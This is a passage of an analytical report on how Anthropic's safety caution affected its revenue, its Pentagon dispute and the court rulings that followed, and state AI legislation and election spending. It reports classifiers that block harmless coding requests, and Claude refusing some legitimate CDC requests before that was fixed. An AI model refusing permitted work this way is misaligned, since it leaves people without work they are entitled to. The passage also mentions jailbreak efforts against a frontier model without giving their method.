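The settlement also inconvenienced users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The original safeguards had mostly affected biologists and security staff, while the new classifier affected programmers, who had brought in much of Anthropic's business.

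### Revenue before and after

The dates don't support blaming the suspension for the sharp slowdown in Anthropic's growth that followed. Fable was unavailable for the last 18 days of the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled, and available on Anthropic's own products throughout the third, when growth slowed.

| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
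| First quarter | $4.7 billion | | Not released |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion (144%) | On sale for about three days |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion (47%) | On sale throughout |

The second- and third-quarter figures come from an amended share-offering document that Anthropic filed on 2 November. If anything, the suspension should have made third-quarter growth look stronger, because it reduced the second-quarter revenue used for comparison. Assuming, as before, that the new model would have raised revenue by 5 to 20 percent, 19 days without it reduced sales by about $120 million to $480 million. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* adds that three days of access were too few for customers to become dependent on Fable. Most could go back to the Claude model they had been using the week before.

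The suspension could have slowed later growth only by driving customers away or making them wary of relying on Anthropic. If many had left, OpenAI should have gained on Anthropic. Instead, the two companies grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter, so Anthropic's lead stopped widening but did not shrink. In both quarters, Anthropic earned roughly $1.70 for every dollar OpenAI earned. In August, about seven weeks after Fable's return, more American businesses in Ramp's payment records were paying Anthropic than OpenAI.

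The retention rule fits the timing better, because it applied to Fable for the first two months of the third quarter. Anthropic acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult to use models with data retention". It had worked on an alternative with more than 100 customers, including every American bank whose failure would threaten the global financial system. Companies do not usually redesign a three-month-old policy with their largest customers unless the policy is losing them business.

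Under the new system, customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays for the storage. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, which also let customers store the data on their own systems. OpenAI therefore had an advantage with privacy-minded customers for a couple of months at most before it began monitoring them too.

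Meanwhile, Anthropic gave up some of the protection by letting eligible customers use Fable with no data retention from 1 September until the new system was ready. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (2026) reports that the first customers got the new system only in late November. For nearly three months, Anthropic could not look for patterns of misuse in those customers' records, although it had called such checks necessary in June. This is a small, temporary case of the downward spiral that Grey and Segerie describe. The new system may give Anthropic most of the safety benefit with much less burden on customers.

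Other causes of the slowdown had little to do with caution. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The safeguards made those models more important, because users ended up on Opus if the classifiers diverted them or if they refused the data rule. Both precautions would have hurt Anthropic less if the fallback model had been better.

OpenAI's models also improved. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable from its subscriptions and charge for each use, because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic announced that Fable would stay in its more expensive plans permanently. Willison explains that few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model.

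Price competition is the only cause with a reported figure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52 percent instead of 47. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1*, points to generally weaker demand, as customers lost enthusiasm for using as many tokens as possible and tried cheaper models.

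| Possible cause of the third-quarter slowdown | When it applied | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 12 June to 1 July | Small; almost all of it fell in the second quarter |
| Retention rule | 9 June to 1 September for eligible customers | Real but unmeasured; mostly among regulated firms |
| Disliked Opus models | Throughout | Unmeasured; made the safeguards more costly |
| Better OpenAI models | From about July | Probably large; forced a change in Anthropic's subscriptions |
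| Price cuts and discounts | Third quarter | About $600 million |

Growth of 144 percent was also bound to slow. Repeating it would have required $28 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic was already buying extra computing power at high short-term prices. The retention rule is the most likely example here of caution hurting Anthropic, but it affected only part of the company's business and lasted about two months after Fable went back on sale.

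### What investors learned

Investors reacted mildly to the suspension. A thinly traded contract that tracked Anthropic's value before its listing fell 3.7 percent, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent. It expected disclosure, rather than demand, to be the problem, because Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice. Anthropic made that disclosure and still listed in November.

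Anthropic's prospectus lists the episode among the risks. Reuters saw a copy before publication, and Business Standard ran its report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic tells investors that similar restrictions could follow and, whatever the final outcome, could cause "significant reputational harm" with customers, partners, employees and investors. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus also discusses Fable's data retention problem.

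The amended filing shows another cost of caution, which could be larger than that of the suspension. Customers whom Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic says stricter enforcement may reduce its growth but cannot say by how much. Not all of these violations concern safety, since a customer can break commercial terms without endangering anyone. But a customer Anthropic turns away for misuse can take its money to a less strict developer, which is the relative loss that careful companies fear.

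### Too much caution or too little

The suspension may look like a political penalty for caution. In April Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Officials who believed this had reason to treat any hole in Fable's safeguards as a threat to national security. The order covered only Anthropic's models, although Anthropic's tests suggested that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released widely and with less alarm, could do the same things. A company that says less about the dangers of its products may attract less government attention.

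Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk, may also have contributed to the suspension. Fortune (2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth used the suspension to boast that he had thrown Anthropic out of his department three months earlier. But the order came from the Commerce Department, which lifted it within three weeks in return for promises that Anthropic was mostly willing to make. Officials who only wanted to punish the company could have kept the suspension in place for longer.

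The opposite reading is that Anthropic was not careful enough. The government did not intervene during the nine weeks when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. It issued the order three days after Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards tuned for a quick release. In a brief test before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a whole range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic published this finding and went ahead with the launch. Thompson asks why a company that thinks its model is so dangerous would release it at all, and then fight a government that takes the danger seriously.

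But waiting longer might not have helped. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a launch in August could have led to a similar report and a similar order. The company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each technique by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. If this scale had existed in June, the dispute might have ended with a fix while the model stayed on sale.

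Anthropic most likely prompted the suspension order by describing its model in frightening terms and then releasing it widely soon afterwards. Keeping access restricted would have avoided the order but lost more sales, and a quieter company might have avoided it without losing any. That gives developers an incentive to say less about danger, which is worse for safety than a few weeks of lost revenue. Anthropic wants the government to apply strong rules equally to every frontier developer. Until it does, Anthropic has promised to let officials test its most capable models before launch, while a rival that has made no such promise can launch without waiting.

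## Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

The June suspension followed a longer quarrel with another part of the government. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes it considered unacceptable. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The effects of the refusal are easier to trace than those in the earlier cases because Anthropic knew which business it had turned down and officials publicly explained why they were punishing it.

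### The two exceptions

Anthropic was an established military supplier when the dispute began. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

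Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. Officials could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. However, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

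In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given what a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

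On 9 January Hegseth made the demand a general rule, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security by labelling the company a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the whole government. Or he might treat Claude as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what it needs.

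Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal label on 3 March. The following morning Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying the label, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

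### What the label does to contractors

Congress created the supply chain risk label to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of sensitive systems. Hegseth applied it under two laws. The older one, section 3252, covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and weapons, and concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply chain risk more broadly. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

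| Measure | What it ordered | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Military contractors must stop all business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Label under section 3252, 3 March | Excludes Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin set it aside |
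| Label under the 2018 law, 3 March | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | In force; the appeals court upheld it |

Hegseth's announcement would have stopped defence contractors from building Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, using it to write those products' code, or using it for unrelated commercial work. Government lawyers later took a much narrower position in court. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the lawyers said the section 3252 label left contractors free to use Claude commercially, for other federal agencies, and even, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system.

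The surviving label blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explains, but they can remain Anthropic's customers for other work. Trade associations told Lin that some of their members would have to re-engineer what they sell to the government, and that they had no clear guidance on products already made with Claude's help. Some contractors may find it simpler to use another company's model for everything.

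### Two courts

Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 label on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled them unlawful. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that section 3252 did not allow the label. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and parts of its case against agencies that had taken no final action.

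Lin based her finding of retaliation largely on the government's own documents. Michael wrote in his four-page memorandum that the risk from Anthropic had "escalated" during the negotiations, partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and recorded no supply chain concern. Lin also thought the 4 March email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

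The government changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not contest this. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with the next version before delivery. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

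The challenge to the 2018 law went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend that label while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the label, two to one.

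Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on two words in the 2018 definition of a supply chain risk, which includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority gave both words neutral meanings. To manipulate is to skilfully arrange or control, and to deny is to decline to allow. The majority wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so in its view Anthropic fits the definition because it trains Claude to behave in certain ways and limits its use.

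The majority was not persuaded by Anthropic's inability to reach installed models, because the Pentagon needs new versions and Anthropic decides how each one behaves. The judges wrote that the department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also thought Hegseth could reasonably break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. They considered the lack of advance notice harmless, because Anthropic later got a chance to object and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

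Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The same definition also lists sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, so she concluded that "manipulate" must mean something similarly hostile and deceptive. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and being labeled a threat.

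The two courts partly ruled on different questions. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is narrower. The courts disagreed about motive. Lin found that officials were punishing criticism, while the appeals court's majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. But Lin was judging a public boycott, a government-wide ban and a label, while the appeals court was judging only an exclusion from military supply. Officials could have had one main reason for excluding Claude from military supply and another for the boycott and the wider ban.

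On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label stands in the meantime, and appeals in both cases could last for years.

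### The case for the Pentagon

Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI company it liked, and her injunctions never required it to keep using Claude. Losing the Pentagon's own business was therefore a normal consequence of refusing its terms, and the legal dispute is about the government's other actions.

The Pentagon also had practical reasons to dislike the two limits. Someone has to decide whether a particular operation counts as mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, and a commander under fire may have no time to ask. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders offered at a December 2025 meeting to consider exceptions, but only if the Pentagon called them in real time. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to this uncertainty, though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He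 writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

Michael was also alarmed by an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the questions raised concerns that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before it applied the label that the company had no objection to that use.

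Government lawyers had one example of Claude's safeguards getting in an agency's way. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. Even so, safeguards designed for the general public can hinder officials doing legitimate work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's similar concern about military use, "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

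These arguments justify choosing another supplier. They also partly support keeping Claude out of products that contractors build for the Pentagon, since a limit can cause the same trouble there. They do not explain why a company that sells boots to the army should stop using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's announcement required, or why the housing finance regulator had to give it up. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

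### What Anthropic lost

The contract was small. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over two years, Anthropic would have received less than it earned in an average two days in the second quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether Anthropic lost all of this money. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. Lin said that if the contracts had not ended, it was because of her injunction.

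In the four weeks before that injunction, the Treasury, the State Department and the Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal staff, cut off Claude or ordered its removal. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Claude. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. The switch is a relative loss in the strict sense, because a rival got the business as a result of the government's measures.

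More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about associating with the company. Investors raised similar concerns. Defence contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for a way to end it. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. It expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

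These billions are a forecast from the declarations before Lin, though press reports sometimes treat them as money already lost. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the label has cost it billions. The forecast depends on the boycott and the government-wide ban, and Lin stopped both after 27 days. Anthropic also had a reason to estimate high, because it needed to show serious harm to win an injunction. The forecast is still plausible, since $3 billion would have been about 9 percent of the $33 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026, and many large companies sell something to the military.

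Anthropic's revenue grew throughout the dispute and more than doubled in the second quarter. The government cited this growth to argue that the company suffered no stigma. Lin gave the argument little weight because most of the growth came after she suspended the measures. But her order did not cover the label under the 2018 law, and that label has been in force since March. The revenue figures therefore suggest that exclusion from military supply alone did Anthropic little commercial damage, though they can't show what a lasting boycott would have done.

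Anthropic warns in its share-offering document that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contract protections, Nolan reports. It also says it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard, and lists a change in the government's view of the company as a risk of selling to public agencies. Companies draft such warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence that customers were leaving in October. The warning was available to investors, who still bought the shares a few weeks later.

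The political loss has lasted longer. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports that in early September, about a week after Lin's ruling, Michael insisted that the label still applied. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products from its systems fell at about the same time. Once a department has rebuilt its systems around other models, it has less reason to return to Anthropic's, even if the company wins in court.

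### Rivals and supporters

OpenAI gained most directly. It reached its deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic lost its place, as one would expect if a careful company's business passes to a less strict rival. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the Pentagon claimed to have agreed on a "safety layer", a set of protections around the model. He dismissed it as "safety theater" and called much of what they said about it lies. Amodei was writing about a competitor on the day his own company was banned, so his account may be biased.

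Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. In January the Pentagon had said it would bring xAI's Grok onto its networks. Hegseth's rule of 9 January covers every contract for AI services, so any new Pentagon contract with xAI or Google should also allow any lawful use. OpenAI presumably had to accept the same clause, whatever its safety layer contained. If so, the clause gives no supplier a right to refuse a lawful operation, and each has to rely on the law and the technical limits of its model.

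Altman took that position with his own employees. At a staff meeting in early March, he told them they might approve of a strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt, a technology news and opinion site, quotes the remark from a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials they appoint normally decide which military operations to carry out, but Techdirt's writer was appalled that Altman would leave such decisions to Hegseth.

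Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. In Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers. Anthropic competes to hire these people, so their support could help it recruit. The backlash did not visibly hurt OpenAI's consumer business, since ChatGPT's audience kept growing.

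Anthropic's other supporters were unusually varied. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians all filed briefs, as did several technology trade associations whose members worried that the government could treat them the same way. This support gave Anthropic some political ground, but many of these groups objected to the label to defend free speech or fair procurement, which doesn't mean they wanted limits on autonomous weapons.

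Anthropic may also have gained customers who admired its stand. Claude's share of visits to chatbot websites grew about fivefold in the year to October 2026, and the dispute brought it enormous publicity midway through that period. But Anthropic's better models probably account for most of the increase.

Claude's abilities helped Anthropic with the government too. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump's ban, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Journalists reported around that time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use the model. Officials who needed Anthropic's technology found ways to get it. A company with an ordinary product could not have counted on that.

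### Safety, refusal or criticism

The government could have been punishing Anthropic for its safety limits, for refusing a customer's demand or for criticising officials in public. The limits alone are the least likely reason, because Anthropic had them for two years while the Pentagon cleared it for classified work and gave it a large contract. They became a problem only when the Pentagon asked the company to remove them.

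Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence that he applied the label because of Anthropic's refusal rather than its criticism. He told the company on 24 February that he would apply it if Anthropic did not accept his terms, and he did so after it refused. Lin thought the timing pointed to criticism as the reason, because the measures came a day after Amodei's public statement. But they also came on 27 February, the deadline Hegseth had set, so the date fits both explanations. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had already questioned in March whether speech was the reason.

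Criticism better explains the scale of the response. A buyer who only wants different terms doesn't need to call a supplier's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", as Trump did, or forbid other companies to trade with it. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement of the boycott. Michael kept negotiating, which also suggests that the contract terms alone did not make Anthropic intolerable. Most likely, Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because it refused its terms, and officials extended the punishment to the rest of Anthropic's business because it had defied them in public.

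If Anthropic's limits were the cause, any developer that restricts military use should expect to be shut out of military work. If refusing the Pentagon's terms was the cause, the risk depends on who the customer is. A bank that dislikes a developer's terms can only take its own business elsewhere, but a government can also threaten the developer's sales to everyone else. Anthropic's rivals gained from that threat, but their lower standards did not cause it. The usual argument that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage explains the lost contract much better than the boycott.

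If public criticism was the cause, a developer could keep its limits and protect itself by negotiating quietly. That would give it an incentive to say less about danger, as the suspension of Fable later did. But the appeals court has made silence less useful as a defence, because under the majority's definition a supplier that enforces the same two limits is a supply chain risk even if it never speaks to the press.

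## Elections, lobbying and laws on AI safety

If a law had set Anthropic's two limits for every military supplier, no rival could have replaced the company at the Pentagon by accepting looser ones. Competitors can't easily agree on such limits themselves, because antitrust law restricts agreements between them. But a company that lobbies for a law may anger rivals, their investors and officials who want fewer rules, and the politicians who sponsor it take a similar risk.

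### Three state laws

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt in the United States to regulate frontier models. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill could drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should set such rules.

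Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken the bill by limiting the state's power to punish a company before any harm had happened, and he accepted several of its changes. The company then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Rogelberg (2026) calls this tentative support in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, as its opponents wanted, because he thought it was too broad and feared it would stifle innovation.

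Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much less demanding. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, but it does not require outside audits. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety policies, so the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

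New York's RAISE Act makes major developers report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people, such as an engineered virus (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Its main author was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer. The original version was stricter, and Jack Clark of Anthropic complained in June 2025 that its fines could endanger smaller companies.

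Governor Kathy Hochul pressed lawmakers to weaken the law's reporting duties and penalties, bringing it closer to California's, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul signed the law in December 2025.

| Law | Anthropic | Other companies and investors | Outcome |
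|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Asked for changes, then gave tentative support | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Endorsed it | OpenAI wanted federal or European compliance to count instead | Signed in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Criticised the original version | Leading the Future, an industry-funded political group, opposed the original and accepted the final version | Signed in weaker form in December 2025 |

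The companies that wanted fewer rules did not prevent regulation, but the rules that passed put little burden on them. Anthropic got laws close to its own practice. Neither law does much to protect a careful company from competition, because a rival can publish a safety plan, follow it and still spend less time testing its models than the careful company does.

### Attempts to override the states

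Republicans in Congress have tried several times to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing them. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed later that year. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

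Trump has since proposed a national framework that would bar states from making their own AI rules. Brown and colleagues found little progress towards it in Washington by June 2026. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a Democrat who works on AI policy, said that members of both parties disliked the idea of cancelling those laws without replacing them.

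Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and that Congress had not overridden the state laws on AI safety by then. Those laws still stand, and the new Congress will probably not override them without setting federal rules.

### Two networks of donors

Most AI election money passes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national law. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who now runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state laws. If he is right, Anthropic's lobbying gave the company a well-funded opponent.

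The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. The Brockmans gave as individuals, and OpenAI later distanced itself from the group.

Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps run the network, said it had raised $30 million from non-profit groups before Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm. That gift equals less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

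| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Wants one national law instead | Would accept a national law only if it is comprehensive |
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by the end of June |
| Spent by the end of June | Over $24 million | $20 million |
| Primaries won by candidates it backed | 25 of 26 | 10 of 11 |

The fundraising totals are uncertain. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) gives Leading the Future's own figure of $140 million, which includes affiliated groups. In June, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that federal filings showed just over $75 million. Part of the difference may be pledged money that had not arrived. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot fully check its total either.

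Anthropic says that nobody may use its gift on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). This condition is less strict than it sounds, because a group that can pay for public education with Anthropic's money has more of its other money left for campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC that backs Democrats (Axios, 2026, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*). Anthropic's executives and employees also gave directly to Public First's main super PAC, and Amodei contributed $1 million.

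### Alex Bores's primary

In November 2025 Leading the Future promised to keep Bores out of Congress as punishment for the RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. The group presented him as a tool of Anthropic, and his primary opponents repeated the charge.

The attack on Bores also prompted spending in his favor. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him, while three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million for him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that about $12 million of the support came from Public First. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million and said he was responding to threats against candidates who wanted regulation.

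Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026) gives an election-night count of 40,106 votes (39 percent) for Lasher and 35,822 (35 percent) for Bores. The groups supporting Bores had spent more than $500 for each vote he received.

The gap was only 4,284 votes, so the attack advertising could have decided the result. But without the attack, Bores would also have lacked much of the money and publicity that helped him. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the pro-regulation group Encode AI, said in Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin attributes the rise to a backlash against the attack, although $19 million of spending in support of Bores could also explain it. Polls during the campaign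 did not settle the question, since in March each side had one suggesting that its own advertising was working, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*.

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He was the expected winner and a former aide to the retiring congressman. Michael Bloomberg, the former New York mayor and Lasher's former boss, put $10 million into a super PAC supporting him (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*). These advantages are enough to explain a four-point victory in a field of eight.

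The result did little to help opponents of regulation, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Unlike Bores, he also wants to halt data centre construction. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as a strategist, wrote that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores. Carson had said a week before the vote that his side would win either way.

Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other lawmakers than about this seat. Kovacevich describes both networks' spending as partly a signal to politicians. As a signal, the attack seems to have backfired, since a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. But Kovacevich accuses Carson's side of trying to "spin" an embarrassing defeat, and Carson's side did lose its most prominent candidate.

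The defence of Bores would also be hard to repeat. Donors could spend $19 million defending one famous candidate, but not that much on each of 20 lawmakers under attack. At the end of June, Public First's main super PAC had less than $500,000 left, compared with $31.5 million at Leading the Future, though Public First's non-profit arm may have had much more.

### Why win rates mislead

Both networks had win rates above 90 percent in the primaries, but most of the candidates they backed would have won without their support. A group can get a high win rate by giving small sums to incumbents in safe seats, who rarely lose.

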